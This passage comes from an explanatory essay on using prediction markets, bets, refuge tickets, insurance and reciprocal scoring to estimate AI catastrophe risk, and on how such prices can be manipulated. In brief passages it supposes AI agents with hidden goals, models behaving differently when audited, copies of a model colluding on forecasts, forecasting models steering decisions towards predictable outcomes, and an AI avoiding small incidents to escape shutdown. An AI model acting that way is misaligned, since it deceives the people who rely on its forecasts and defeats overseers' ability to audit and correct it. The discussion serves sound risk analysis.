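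When each volunteer traded alone, some did manipulate prices. The worse urn ended with the higher price in about 22% of cases when prices affected the decision, compared with 17% to 19% when they didn't. The effect was small, given that successful manipulation paid about five times as much as honest trading on average.

In a second experiment with pairs of traders, Teschner and his co-authors found no manipulation. The second trader could correct a false price and profit from doing so. They conclude that manipulation may not be a serious problem in practice, but their data are too imprecise to support that conclusion. Among lone traders, manipulation had added 5.7 points to the combined pricing error in the situations that rewarded it. For pairs, the estimate was −0.6 points with a standard error of 5, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect as large as the one for lone traders.

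People may also be worse at trading dishonestly than AI agents would be. The experimenters admit that even they were tempted to trade honestly out of habit. An agent that calculated its expected profit from each strategy would not have that habit, and could place a false order in the last second.

### Making the decision partly random

A decision-maker can make lies costly by sometimes choosing the option that looks worse. Chen, Kash and others showed in 2011 that this can restore honest forecasting if every option has some chance of being chosen.

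Suppose the regulator picks the rules that look safer 95% of the time and the other rules 5% of the time. Bets on an option that it picks with probability d pay 1/d times the normal amount, so bets on the unlikely option pay 20 times as much. A trader's expected profit from a bet then doesn't depend on which option is the favourite. The trader who knows that light rules carry a 5% risk expects to make $939 by correcting that price, without needing to change the decision. Pushing the price for strict rules from 2% to 6% would now reduce that trader's expected profit by $189.

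Keeping traders honest this way adds risk. If the true risks are 2% and 20%, choosing the worse rules 5% of the time raises the overall risk of catastrophe from 2% to 2.9%. The regulator could choose them only 1% of the time, but bets on them would then have to pay 100 times as much as ordinary bets. For a market that opened at 20%, the sponsor's greatest possible loss would rise from about $16,000 to $1.6 million. The regulator would also have to keep its promise when chance selected the dangerous option. Hudson points out that people often can't commit to this when an option is bad enough.

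In the urn experiment, making the decision partly random did not noticeably reduce manipulation, and it led to the worse urn 40% of the time, compared with 22% when the decision-maker always followed the prices. Teschner and colleagues acknowledge that another random rule might have done better, but theirs added far more wrong choices than manipulation caused.

Choosing at random does not stop a trader who cares about the decision from lying. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) notes that experts often do care, for example when a company forecasts the results of its own business decisions. Suppose strict rules would cost the AI company $1 million. If the regulator always followed the prices, the company could push the price for strict rules above 20% at no cost, because those bets would be void. Under the random rule, its cheapest lie is to move both prices to about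 11%, with the price for strict rules slightly higher. This costs an expected $946 and raises the chance of light rules from 5% to 95%, which is worth $900,000 to the company. To make the lie unprofitable, b would have to be about $9.5 million, and the sponsor could then lose over $300 million.

### Forecasters who compete with each other

Hudson proposes a different answer for decision-makers who consult AI forecasters. At least two forecasters predict the result of each option. After the decision, each forecaster receives its own score minus the average score of the others. The payments add to zero, so one forecaster can gain only what others lose.

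In the example of the 50% and 75% accident risks, a lone expert preferred the second rule because its result was easier to predict. If two forecasters give the same honest answer, the easier question raises both scores equally, so each still receives zero and has no reason to steer the regulator towards the second rule.

The regulator also needs a suitable way to choose when the forecasts differ. In one version, it takes the most favourable forecast for each option and picks the option that looks best. Suppose one forecaster falsely claims that the first rule carries an 80% risk, while the other says 50%. The regulator uses the 50% and chooses the first rule anyway. With b at $100, the liar expects to lose $22 to the honest forecaster. A forecaster who falsely makes an option look safe also expects to lose money, because the regulator will choose that option and the claim will be tested.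 Saying that the second rule carried only a 10% risk would lead to an expected loss of $119.

Hudson proves that under this kind of zero-sum competition, the regulator chooses the best option in every equilibrium when all the forecasters know the true risks. No other kind of symmetric rule can achieve this. We should therefore not expect an AI system trained only to be accurate to happen to give honest conditional forecasts.

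In a small simulation with eight possible actions, models trained only for accuracy learned to steer decisions towards predictable results. Models trained to compete forecast the results of all the actions more accurately and led to better decisions. Competition also removed much of the steering from models that had already learned it. Hudson also shows that adding some randomness to the decision can reward honest forecasts about rejected options, with no chance of choosing one that the decision-maker finds unacceptable.

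Without the assumption that forecasters share the same information, the method can reward a false forecast. In the example of strict and light rules, with b at $10,000, suppose only one forecaster knows that light rules carry a 5% risk. The other honestly says 20%, and both say 2% for strict rules. If the first forecaster is honest, the regulator chooses strict rules and both forecasters receive zero. If the first forecaster instead says 1.9% for light rules, the regulator chooses those, and that forecaster expects to win $761 because 1.9% is still much closer to the true risk than 20%. Traders join prediction markets because they think they know something others don't, so the method suits a panel of similar AI systems better than an open market.

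The forecasters must also be real competitors. If one company owned both, its total payment would be zero whatever they said, so it could have them give whichever answers suited it. Copies of one model might do the same if they optimized for their combined score.

Competition also fails to protect the decision from a forecaster with a large enough stake in it. Suppose light rules carry a 20% risk, and one forecaster works for the company that would lose $1 million under strict rules. That forecaster can report a 1.9% risk for light rules and get them chosen, at an expected cost of $3,076. The other forecaster can't prevent this by reporting honestly, because the regulator uses the most favourable forecast.

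Another approach is to pay an adviser according to the outcome. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, study an adviser who recommends an action and forecasts only what will happen if the decision-maker takes it. A regulator could reward the adviser for recommending the safest option by promising a bonus if no catastrophe occurs. But strict rules raise the chance of earning that bonus by only 18 percentage points, so an adviser who would lose $1 million under those rules would need a bonus of more than about $5.6 million to recommend them.

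## Rules on who may trade, and ways to check a price

Paying for honest advice becomes very expensive when the adviser has a million dollars at stake in the decision. An exchange can instead keep such people out, limit how much they bet, or identify them so that other traders can allow for their motives. But each of these rules can also discourage people who know something about the risk from trading.

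### Finding out who is behind an account

An exchange that verifies identities links each account to a person or company. This makes it harder for one operator to pose as many traders or to trade with itself, and lets investigators check whether a trader works for a company with an interest in the price. An operator can still evade verification by paying others to open accounts or by trading through shell companies.

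Verification may also keep out employees with bad news. An engineer whose laboratory skipped a safety test might buy YES anonymously, but not on an exchange that records the engineer's employer and might have to produce that record in court.

A labelling rule would require operators to declare which accounts an AI agent controls, who runs it and which model it uses. This would help traders count separate opinions instead of accounts.

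An exchange would struggle to catch operators who leave off the label. Of the wallets that Bitquery classed as machines based on the timing of their orders, 77% had a custom username, compared with 67% of all wallets, and fewer than 10% had no account profile. A label also wouldn't cover a person who asks a chatbot for a probability and places the order by hand.

Public labels would make a successful agent easy to copy, which would leave its operator with less profit to spend on research. An exchange could reduce this problem by publishing only the combined position of all accounts that use each model, perhaps after a day's delay.

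To find out why an agent traded, an auditor would need the agent's instructions, model version and written reasoning, and the probability it estimated before each order. If the agent estimated a 1% risk and then bought YES at 5 cents, the auditor would know that it had a reason other than its forecast. But an operator could get the agent to record a probability that justifies the trade, or the written reasoning might omit the real motive. The records would also contain trade secrets, so some well-informed firms might not trade unless auditors kept the records confidential.

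### Limiting the size of a bet

A position limit caps what one trader can hold, so that a rich trader can't dominate the price. Smart and colleagues point out that much of the evidence that prediction markets are accurate comes from exchanges with strict limits. PredictIt, for example, had a limit of $3,500 per market in 2025. Newer platforms allow far larger positions, and in 2024 Kalshi announced that it could handle single trades of up to $100 million.

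Suppose a hundred traders with $1,000 each put the risk of catastrophe at 10%, and a newcomer with $60,000 trades as if it were 50%. Under Smart and colleagues' formula, the newcomer raises the price to 25%, or to only 11.4% if each trader is limited to $3,500. But the limit has the same effect on the price if the newcomer is right. It also restricts the small minority of skilled traders who correct most mistakes.

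On a low-priced contract, it matters whether a limit is set in dollars or in shares. At a YES price of 10 cents, $3,500 buys 35,000 YES shares but only about 3,900 NO shares, so a dollar limit lets someone who wants to raise the price buy nine times as many shares as someone who wants to lower it. A limit on the number of shares would treat them equally.

The newcomer could evade the $3,500 limit by opening 18 accounts, so an exchange also has to add up the positions of accounts with the same owner or operator. How well this works depends on the exchange's identity checks. An exchange could also set a combined limit for all accounts that use the same model, but this would shut out customers who had given their agents different information.

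Smart and colleagues think limits on trade sizes or budgets are worth considering, at least for election markets and where an exchange can enforce them. For a catastrophe contract with eight traders, a limit would prevent the largest distortions, but the price would still reflect very little knowledge.

### Why disclosure can work better than a ban

A ban on interested parties could cover AI companies, their employees, campaign groups, officials who will act on the price, and anyone who helps decide how the contract settles. The purpose is to prevent manipulation and stop people from profiting by causing the event. An interested party could still tip off a friend or use a relative's account.

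The ban also keeps out inside information. *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (Anti-Corruption Data Collective, 2026) examines 66,425 "longshot" bets, in which one wallet spent at least $2,500 within an hour at an average price of 35 cents or less. These bets won 14% of the time overall, but 52% of the time on military contracts. The researchers treat the higher rate as a possible sign of insider trading, though they acknowledge that bettors can also win often because the public has misjudged an event.

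If insiders did place those bets, their buying moved prices towards the truth. The researchers consider the risk of insider trading highest when a small group makes decisions for an institution. An AI laboratory's decision to release or delay a model is one such case.

Under a disclosure rule, people with a stake in the price can trade, but everyone else is told about that stake. In the earlier example, Alice had private news that put the risk of catastrophe at either 5% or 20%, and Bob set the final price after seeing her trade. Suppose the two kinds of news are equally likely, and 30% of traders in Alice's position would gain enough from a low displayed risk to lie about bad news. The table shows the typical gap between the final price and the risk implied by Alice's news, measured as the square root of the average squared gap.

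| Rule | Typical gap |
|---|---|
| No rule, and interests stay hidden | 5.1 points |
| A ban that half the interested traders evade | 4.8 points |
| A ban that they all obey | 4.1 points |
| Disclosure, but Bob learns nothing from interested traders | 4.1 points |
| Disclosure, and interested traders prove their news by overshooting | 0 |

Even if Bob ignores everyone who has declared an interest, the price is as accurate as under a perfect ban. If he can interpret their trades, it is more accurate. This assumes that traders declare the full size of their interest, but a company could easily understate what it would gain from avoiding new rules, and nobody could check the figure precisely.

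Bans make more sense for people who can cause the accident or vote on how the contract settles. Disclosure would not stop them from doing either, and removing the motive is worth losing the information from their trades.

An operator also can't disclose a goal it doesn't know its agent has. In the example, Alice could prove that her news was good by reporting a 98% chance of no catastrophe, because a lie of that size would cost the whole $3,000 her company stood to gain. But suppose training had also given her agent a preference for low catastrophe prices, strong enough that it would give up another $3,000 to get one. The agent would then report 98% even if the news was bad, and Bob would wrongly set the risk at 5%. If Bob knows only that some agents have hidden goals, he faces the earlier problem of unknown incentives, which the operator's honest declaration does not solve.

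Testing could reveal some of these goals. An auditor could give several models the same evidence and instructions, and check whether one consistently traded towards a lower catastrophe price. The auditor might not know whether a goal or a forecasting error caused this, but readers could adjust for either. The test would fail if the model behaved differently when it detected an audit.

### US rules in late 2026

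The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates prediction markets in the United States. According to the law firm Katten, the law allows it to prohibit contracts that involve terrorism, assassination, war, gaming, illegal activity or other activities it considers similar. The law does not specifically list AI accidents.

On December 4, 2026, the CFTC approved a rule on how it will use this power. Gayed (2026) explains in *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* that a contract "involves" one of these activities only if the activity determines how the contract settles. Even then, the CFTC must consider whether the contract is against the public interest before prohibiting it. The rule takes effect 60 days after publication in the government's official journal.

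A contract on a terrorist attack that used AI would therefore fall within the rule, while a contract on an accidental loss of control probably would not, unless the CFTC decided that such an accident was similar to a listed activity. The proposed version of the rule, the CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), lists the factors the agency would weigh, including how much information the price provides, threats to the market's integrity and whether the exchange can administer the contract. A human-extinction contract would do badly on the last factor, since the exchange could not pay the winners.

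Congress may go further. On November 19, the Senate passed the DEATH BETS Act, which would prohibit contracts tied to terrorism, assassination, war, US military operations or an individual's death. *Senate passes first-ever prediction market bill as Democrats turn up heat* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the bill would also cover a contract that never mentions death if a person's death would probably decide the result. The House had not yet passed the bill.

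Contracts on human extinction or on an AI accident with 500 deaths would probably be illegal under that test, but a contract on whether an AI accident caused $100 million in damage might remain legal. The bill applies only to exchanges and clearinghouses that the CFTC oversees, so a ban could push catastrophe betting towards sites with weaker identity checks.

Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, wrote in February that the company doesn't "list markets directly tied to death". Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, has called markets on conflicts a "complicated question" but defended the information they provide.

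A separate CFTC rule will require US exchanges to collect data on traders' identities from January 29, 2027, according to Tupikova (2026), in *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*. The data required in the proposed version included each customer's name, address, occupation and employer, according to the law firm Seward & Kissel. Exchanges would have to keep these records for at least five years after a contract ended, so until at least 2105 for a contract that ran until 2100.

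The proposal also set a default reporting level of 25 contracts, according to FindKnowDo's *CFTC Proposes Futures Reporting Regime for Event Contracts*. If each contract pays $1, a position of that size is worth at most $25, so even small traders could appear in the reports. The CFTC could use the reports to look for linked accounts, but readers of the price would not see the traders' names.

An exchange that knows a customer works for an AI company could block them from trading contracts on that company's systems. The CFTC's proposed requirement to collect the names of traders' employers would apply to the exchanges behind Kalshi and Polymarket's US platform, according to DeFi Rate's *CFTC Proposes Employer, Occupation Reporting Requirement for Prediction Market Traders*. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) reports that the CFTC's enforcement division issued an advisory on prediction markets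 in February 2026, after an exchange closed two insider-trading cases against its own members.

Both Polymarket and Kalshi allow automated trading. The customer details in the CFTC's proposal would help identify who owns an account, but a name and an employer don't show whether the owner or an AI agent chose a trade.

### Separate prices for people and AI agents

If an exchange could tell people from AI agents, it could run the same contract in two markets, one for verified humans and one for declared AI agents. It would have to keep each group out of the other's market, because otherwise traders would buy in the cheaper market and sell in the more expensive one until the prices matched.

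Suppose humans price an extinction contract at 3 cents and AI agents price it at 10 cents. The agents may think extinction is more likely than the humans do. But both groups could believe the risk is 10%, with the humans paying less because they expect a dollar to be worth only 28 cents to them afterwards. The models could also all overestimate rare events, or their customers could have told them to buy YES. The gap alone doesn't show which explanation is right or which price is closer to the truth.

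Comparing the gap across contracts could help narrow down its cause. If it arose because money would be worthless after extinction, it should mostly disappear on a contract about an AI accident that killed 500 people. If it also appeared on contracts about earthquakes and epidemics, the models' estimates are probably wrong for rare events in general. If it appeared only on AI contracts and widened just before a vote on AI regulation, there would be better reason to suspect manipulation.

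Matching prices would not prove that either was right, because people might have asked the same models for advice, or two different errors might happen to produce the same price. Splitting the market also makes each half easier to manipulate. If an LMSR sponsor splits a liquidity parameter (b) of $10,000 equally between the two markets, the expected cost of pushing one of them from 10% to 2% falls from $843 to about $421.

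A less drastic version would keep everyone in one market and publish how many YES and NO shares each group holds. Either group could still correct the shared price, and readers could see whether AI agents were mostly betting on catastrophe or against it.

### Comparing the price with forecasting panels

A reader can also check a price against forecasts from people who have no money in the market. The Forecasting Research Institute collected such forecasts from 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The median superforecaster put the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. The superforecasters' figure for an AI catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of humanity was 0.01% by 2030 and 2.13% by 2100.

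The organisers could not reward anyone for correctly predicting extinction, so for the long-range questions they rewarded people for predicting what other forecasters would say. This gives participants a reason to take the question seriously, but it rewards them for agreeing with other forecasters, who may be wrong.

These forecasts are now mainly of historical interest, because participants last updated them a month before ChatGPT's release. The median superforecaster expected the most expensive AI training run by 2024 to cost $35 million, while GPT-4, released in 2023, seems to have cost about $60 million. They may therefore have underestimated AI progress, which affected their view of the risk. When the organisers asked superforecasters to assume that AI with human-level general abilities would arrive by 2070, their extinction forecast rose from 0.225% in that survey to 1%.

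The choice of experts may have mattered too. About 42% of them had attended effective altruism meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and concern about AI risk is common in that movement. The wording of a question can matter even more. The public's median estimate of existential risk was 5% with one wording and 1 in 15 million with another.

The more recent Metaculus forecast of 2% falls between the forecasts of the tournament's two groups, and all three are far below Manifold's 14%. This is a reason to suspect that Manifold's price is too high, but not a strong one, because the panels could share a mistake and many of the same people read each other's forecasts.

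Panel members may also use AI now, and busy ones have good reason to, since the best AI systems seem to forecast about as accurately as superforecasters. If more than half the members adopt the same model's estimate, it becomes the panel's median. A panel that agreed with a market full of AI agents might then just be repeating the agents' forecast. Organisers could ask members for one forecast before they consult AI and another afterwards, though they would have to trust members not to use AI for the first.

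### Comparing contracts with different dates

A catastrophe by 2035 must be at least as likely as the same catastrophe by 2030, because the longer period includes the shorter one. If YES cost 8 cents on the 2030 contract and 6 cents on the 2035 contract, a trader could buy NO on the first and YES on the second for a total of 98 cents. Together they would pay at least $1 whatever happened. At least one price must therefore be wrong, though a profit of 2 cents after several years may not persuade anyone to correct it.

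Prices can also be implausible without breaking this rule. If the 2030 contract traded at 5 cents and the 2035 contract at 30, the prices would imply a 25/95, or about 26%, chance of a catastrophe between those dates, given none before. A reader could ask what would make those five years so dangerous.

Prices can look inconsistent even if nobody manipulated them. In the earlier example, traders who put the risk at 1% would not bet against a YES price of about 5 cents on a one-year contract or 33 cents on a ten-year contract, because they wanted to earn interest elsewhere. If buyers pushed both prices to those levels, the difference would look like a 29% risk in the last nine years. Consistent prices can also be wrong, since a manipulator can push several contracts at once and bots may then keep the false prices in line with each other.

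### Comparing the price with long-term interest rates

People who expect to die soon have less reason to save and more reason to borrow and spend. If enough people feared extinction, lenders would demand higher interest. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish used this argument in 2023 to suggest that financial markets did not expect transformative AI in the next few decades.

In a standard economic model, the long-term interest rate after inflation is roughly

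r = δ + h + γg,

where δ measures people's impatience, h is the annual chance of extinction, g is the growth rate of consumption and γ is the aversion to risk used earlier. A 10% risk of extinction spread over ten years makes h about 1.1%, so it should add about 1.1 percentage points to the ten-year rate. A 1% risk should add about 0.1 points.

This check has two advantages. Bond markets are so large that an AI company could hardly move them to hide a risk, and someone who fears extinction can sell bonds and spend the money while still alive. The holder of a YES share on extinction can benefit only by selling it to another trader before extinction happens.

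The main weakness is that other things also affect interest rates. If AI were expected to raise annual growth by 1 percentage point and γ were 1, interest rates would rise by about as much as they would for the 10% extinction risk. A high rate could therefore reflect expectations of faster growth or of extinction, though a low rate would be evidence against both. Inflation worries and government borrowing also affect rates, which makes them even harder to interpret.

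Interest rates are also too weak a test to settle the disagreement between Manifold and Metaculus. A 14% risk spread evenly until 2100 should add about 0.2 percentage points to long-term rates, and a 2% risk about 0.03. Nobody could reliably detect a difference that small. Interest rates are more useful for testing claims that extinction is likely within a decade or two, but only if bond traders have thought about AI.

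### Checking whether unexplained jumps reverse

If the price of a catastrophe contract jumps when there is no public news, the reader can learn more about the cause by waiting. A quick return to the old price suggests that someone manipulated the price or made a mistake. If the price stays high and alarming news follows, the buyer probably had inside information.

Either conclusion can be wrong. In the Manifold experiment, about three-fifths of a typical push remained after two months, so a lasting jump doesn't prove that traders had new information. A reversal might also follow a real scare that ended well. A manipulator can avoid the test by moving the price slightly every day.

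The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's findings suggest that traders should take some price jumps seriously. In the last twelve hours before Polymarket's military contracts closed, more longshot bets backed the winning side than the losing side. Some AI bots already look for such bets and alert traders who may want to copy them. This could bring inside information into the price faster. But a manipulator could imitate an insider by placing a large bet from a new wallet and letting the bots push the price further.

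An analyst could also look for wallets with repeated winning bets on other AI events, such as delays to new models, and check their positions in the catastrophe contract. Such a record would show that the trader has skill or inside knowledge about AI companies, though not necessarily about extinction.

A newspaper or regulator can at least use a 30-day average instead of the price at one moment. If someone pushes a contract from 10% to 2% for a day, the average falls only to 9.7%. To bring the average down to 2%, the manipulator would have to hold the price there for all 30 days. In the earlier LMSR example, doing so cost about $25,300 on average if other traders restored the price every day, but only $843 if nobody did.

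## Contracts that pay before a catastrophe, or without one

Averaging a price over a month makes it harder to manipulate, but traders killed by human extinction still can't collect on their YES shares. Some designs avoid this problem by having traders bet on smaller disasters or by paying the pessimist in advance. Others use the price of something people would want before a disaster, or pay forecasters for agreeing with each other.

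### Betting on near misses

A near-miss contract is an ordinary YES-or-NO contract on a survivable event that tends to precede or accompany the catastrophe. Armstrong's examples in *Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses* include a large meteor passing between the Earth and the Moon, and a conventional war involving nuclear powers. For AI, the event could be an accident that kills 500 people or a documented loss of control. An exchange can open a new contract every year, so people who underestimate the danger lose money before a catastrophe occurs.

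The price gives only the chance of a near miss. The chance of a catastrophe is

n·c + u,

where n is the chance of a near miss, c is the chance that a near miss leads to a catastrophe, and u is the chance of a catastrophe with no near miss first. If n is 20%, c is 4% and u is 0.2%, the total is 1%. The contract pays nobody for being right about c or u.

One can estimate the chance of extinction by extrapolating from contracts on smaller disasters. Deaths in wars and epidemics roughly follow a power law, in which the chance of more than x deaths is proportional to x^(−α). If a contract on more than 500 deaths from AI trades at 10 cents and one on more than 50,000 trades at 2 cents, a hundredfold increase in deaths makes the event a fifth as likely, so α is about 0.35. Extending the same curve to 8 billion deaths gives a 0.03% chance of extinction.

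If the second contract traded at 3 cents instead of 2, the extrapolation would give 0.13%, more than four times as high. In an LMSR market with b at $10,000, a manipulator could move the price that one cent at an expected cost of about $19. People who expect AI to go straight from killing few people to killing everyone would reject the extrapolation.

The relationship between near misses and catastrophes can also change. Suppose the annual risk is 20% for a near miss and 1% for a catastrophe. Laboratories then learn to prevent small accidents without fixing their causes, so the risk of a near miss falls to 5% while the risk of a catastrophe stays at 1%. A reader who still assumes one catastrophe for every twenty near misses would estimate the risk of catastrophe at 0.25%. An AI system with dangerous aims could have the same effect if it avoided minor incidents that might lead its operators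 to shut it down.

Someone also has to establish that a loss of control happened. *Evidence Markets* (2026) proposes markets that a language model settles using evidence the traders submit. This would reward traders for finding incidents, but their forecasts would then depend partly on what they planned to submit. An AI company could withhold its records, and an agent holding YES shares could send the model hundreds of doubtful reports.

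### Paying the pessimist first

In January 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan paid Eliezer Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by January 1, 2030. Because Caplan paid upfront, Yudkowsky, the pessimist, could spend the money before any catastrophe.

Suppose the optimist pays X now and is owed R after T years. Let i be the annual interest rate after inflation, and d the chance that the pessimist fails to pay even though humanity survives. The bet breaks even for the optimist when

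(1 − q)(1 − d)·R = X·(1 + i)^T,

which gives an implied probability of catastrophe of

q = 1 − X·(1 + i)^T / ((1 − d)·R).

With 2% interest and no risk of default, Caplan's bet breaks even at a 35% chance of catastrophe. A 10% risk of default lowers the break-even point to 28%. With a 35% risk of default, Caplan's bet would be bad even if catastrophe were impossible. One reader thought the biggest uncertainty was whether both men would remember the bet and bother to settle it.

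The formula assumes that Caplan would otherwise have spent the $100 on something he could enjoy before any catastrophe. If he would have saved it, extinction would have made his savings worthless too, so he needs to consider only the futures in which he survives. In those, the bet pays $200 and his savings would have grown to $129, so he should accept even if he thinks extinction is 90% likely. Caplan himself said the bet was mainly about whether interest rates would stay below 5.5% after inflation, the rate at which $100 doubles in 13 years.

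Yudkowsky's side of the bet has a similar problem. The economist Scott Sumner asked how the bet differed from any other loan, since nobody has to repay a mortgage after the world ends. Anyone who could borrow $100 at 3% after inflation would owe only $147 in 2030, so they should prefer the loan to the bet, however likely they think extinction is.

Yudkowsky had another reason to bet. He had lost two large bets in 2016, and he joked that he was using Caplan's record of winning bets to save the world. He warned that the bet did not necessarily show a strong belief.

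Greg Colbourn, who expects AI to cause a catastrophe soon, made a larger bet in 2024. An animal-welfare donor gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they owe the donor €20,000, adjusted for inflation. This is equivalent to a loan at about 21% a year after inflation. Assuming 5% interest and a 10% risk of default, the donor breaks even at a 34% chance of catastrophe.

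Critics told Colbourn that he could have borrowed more cheaply. He replied that banks wouldn't lend to him because his income was irregular, although he could get loans backed by cryptocurrency at about 10%. He mainly wanted to fund PauseAI and show how seriously he took the risk. He thought there was about a 50% chance he would never have to repay, but someone who thought the risk was much lower might have accepted the same terms for the publicity.

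Collateral would remove most of the risk of default, but it would also defeat the purpose of the bet. If Colbourn had to lock up €20,000 to receive €10,000, he would have less to spend before the catastrophe than if he had never made the bet.

AI agents could use these bets to create misleading evidence cheaply. Suppose a campaign group believes the risk is 1%. Its agent could accept Caplan's terms at an expected cost of about $53 per bet in today's money, and the group could say it was betting as if the risk were above 35%. An AI company could make the risk look low by paying people $100 now in return for $130 in 13 years. The implied probability of catastrophe would be 0.5%, but the company would be making an ordinary loan at 2% interest. An agent that expected its operator to shut it down before the repayment date might accept any terms, so the lender would need a contract with the operator.

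### Tickets to a refuge

Hanson's alternative is a market in tickets to a shelter. In *Refuge Markets*, he imagines a refuge in a mine with years of food and power, housing forty hunter-gatherers or subsistence farmers, ten technical experts and thirty amateurs. A ticket gives its holder one of the amateur places for a set period. Its price should rise as people become more worried about a disaster in that period, and its owner can sell it before any disaster happens.

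The price of a refuge ticket would also depend on the cost of accommodation, interest rates and people's wealth. *Compare Refuge, Resort* therefore pairs each refuge with a simple resort that offers similar living conditions but little protection. The measure of risk is the number of resort tickets needed to buy one refuge ticket.

Suppose a month at the resort costs $1,000. Let p be the chance of a disaster that month, g the amount by which the refuge raises a person's chance of surviving it, and W the value that buyers place on survival. A refuge ticket should cost

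$1,000 + p·g·W.

If p is 0.1%, g is 50% and W is $2 million, the ticket costs $2,000, the price of two resort tickets. But if buyers value survival at $10 million, the same price implies a risk of 0.02%. A reader needs to know both g and W to work out the probability from the price.

Comparing policies is easier. Hanson suggests tickets valid only if a government adopts a certain policy. If a refuge ticket costs 1.5 resort tickets with the policy and 2 without it, the extra paid for protection is half as large with the policy. The policy then appears to halve the risk, provided it doesn't change g or W.

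A reader of Hanson's blog objected that people in power would seize the tickets in a crisis. Hanson answers this kind of concern by saying there need only be a substantial chance that the refuge will honour them. Comparisons between policies would be wrong only if traders expected the policy to affect that chance.

Refuge tickets have a more serious weakness for AI risk. If an AI system could find and kill people in shelters, the refuge would offer no protection and the ticket would cost no more than a stay at the resort. The price would therefore not reflect the disasters that worry some people most. The market would also be small. At $2,000 each, a month's tickets for all thirty amateur places would cost $60,000, so a campaign group's agent could raise the price by buying a few and leaving them unused. Hanson accepts that a sponsor would have to subsidise the refuge because ticket sales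 would not cover its costs.

### Insurance and catastrophe bonds

Investors in a catastrophe bond put up money in advance and receive interest, but lose some or all of the money if a stated disaster occurs. In 2026, the insurer AXA XL obtained $67.5 million of protection from such a bond, which pays investors 6% a year on top of ordinary interest, according to Artemis, a trade news site. If p is the annual chance that investors lose everything, i is the safe interest rate and s is the extra interest, they break even when

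(1 − p)(1 + i + s) = 1 + i, so p = s/(1 + i + s).

With a safe rate of 4%, the 6% payment implies a risk of about 5.5% a year. Investors' actual estimate is probably lower, because they want to be paid for taking risks as well as for their expected losses.

Nobody had issued a bond like this for AI as of June 2026. Leung, Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the lack of an accepted trigger (*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, 2026). The bond could pay out when a company suspended a faulty model, for example, but the suspension might have little to do with how much insured customers lost. The company would also control the trigger, and if it or its agent held the bond, it might delay the suspension to protect its investment.

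Even cyber attacks, which have a longer record than AI accidents, are hard to cover this way. Evans (2026), in *ILS will return to the cyber conversation in time*, reports that no cyber catastrophe bonds appeared in the market's usual format between January and early September 2026.

Insurance premiums also give some information about risk, and *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) argues that insurance would encourage more accurate assessments of AI. But one faulty model can cause losses for many customers at once. Leung and colleagues examined 26 insurance products and exclusions and found no public product that covers the combined losses such a failure could cause across insurers.

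Insurance also has a limit, which is a more serious problem for readers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) considers requiring leading AI developers to insure against certain catastrophes, and predicts that the supply of cover would fail much beyond $500 million. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) predicts that the private market as a whole could cope with catastrophes costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars. Both amounts are far below the cost of a disaster that threatens humanity.

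An insurance policy with a $500 million limit pays the same for an accident that costs $500 million as for one that costs $5 trillion, and nothing after extinction. The premium therefore doesn't measure how the risk is divided between large accidents and much larger ones.

An AI company can also insure itself through a captive, an insurer that it owns. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* points out that a captive has little reason to protect its credit rating, so it may take on more risk than an outside insurer would. The company could present the captive's low premium as evidence that its AI systems were safe. Developers could instead form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, as nuclear power operators did. The members would know more about each other's safety than an outside insurer would, but they would all benefit from a low premium that made their systems look safe.

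### Paying forecasters to agree

Another approach is to bet on future opinion. *Bets on an Extreme Future* suggests betting on how people will bet when they are closer to the event and presumably know more. For example, a contract could pay 12 cents in 2030 if a panel then put the risk of extinction at 12%. Traders could collect while they were alive, but they would be predicting the panel's opinion rather than extinction itself.

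Reciprocal scoring can reward forecasters without waiting for a catastrophe. It divides them into two teams, and each person predicts the other team's median forecast. If everyone expects the other team to work hard and be honest, the best way to predict its median should be to estimate the truth. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend the method for questions about humanity's survival in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*.

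In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tested this with 1,284 people, who forecast quantities such as Covid cases and oil prices about four weeks ahead. One group could win prizes for accuracy, another for matching the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a third by lottery. On a standardised measure of error, where lower is better, the median score was −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the matching group and −0.34 for the lottery group. Predicting the panel therefore worked about as well as predicting the outcome, though slightly worse on a second measure that used each person's full range of forecasts.

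However, the superforecasters on that panel could also win prizes for predicting the outcomes correctly. A panel on human extinction could not win such prizes, so both teams might settle on an answer that was easy to guess. Karger and colleagues give the example of three forecasters who win a prize only if they all name the same number of future pandemic deaths. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search or 500 million after serious work. Each is an equilibrium, because anyone who changes their answer alone loses the prize. The first two stop being equilibria if everyone knows that at least one forecaster will always do the serious work.

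A self-resolving market applies a similar idea to trading. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a market in which traders change the probability one at a time, with a small chance that the market closes after each change. The final trader's probability then replaces the real outcome, and earlier traders receive what the LMSR would pay on average if that probability were correct. Suppose b is $100 and a trader raises the market's probability of catastrophe from 10% to 20%. That trader earns $8.49 if the final trader reports 25%, and loses $7.72 if the final trader reports 5%. The last few traders receive a flat fee, because they could otherwise profit by misleading the final trader.

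Scoring traders against the final trader's report rewards honesty if each trader has separate evidence and the final trader has seen enough of it. Any one trader then has little influence on the final report, which should be close to the truth on average. If all traders repeat the opening price, they earn nothing. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium, but they call for experiments to test whether the market works in practice.

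*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) questions settling ordinary prediction markets at their own final price. It describes a market settled this way as a bubble, because nothing outside the market determines what the shares are worth.

### When the other forecasters are copies

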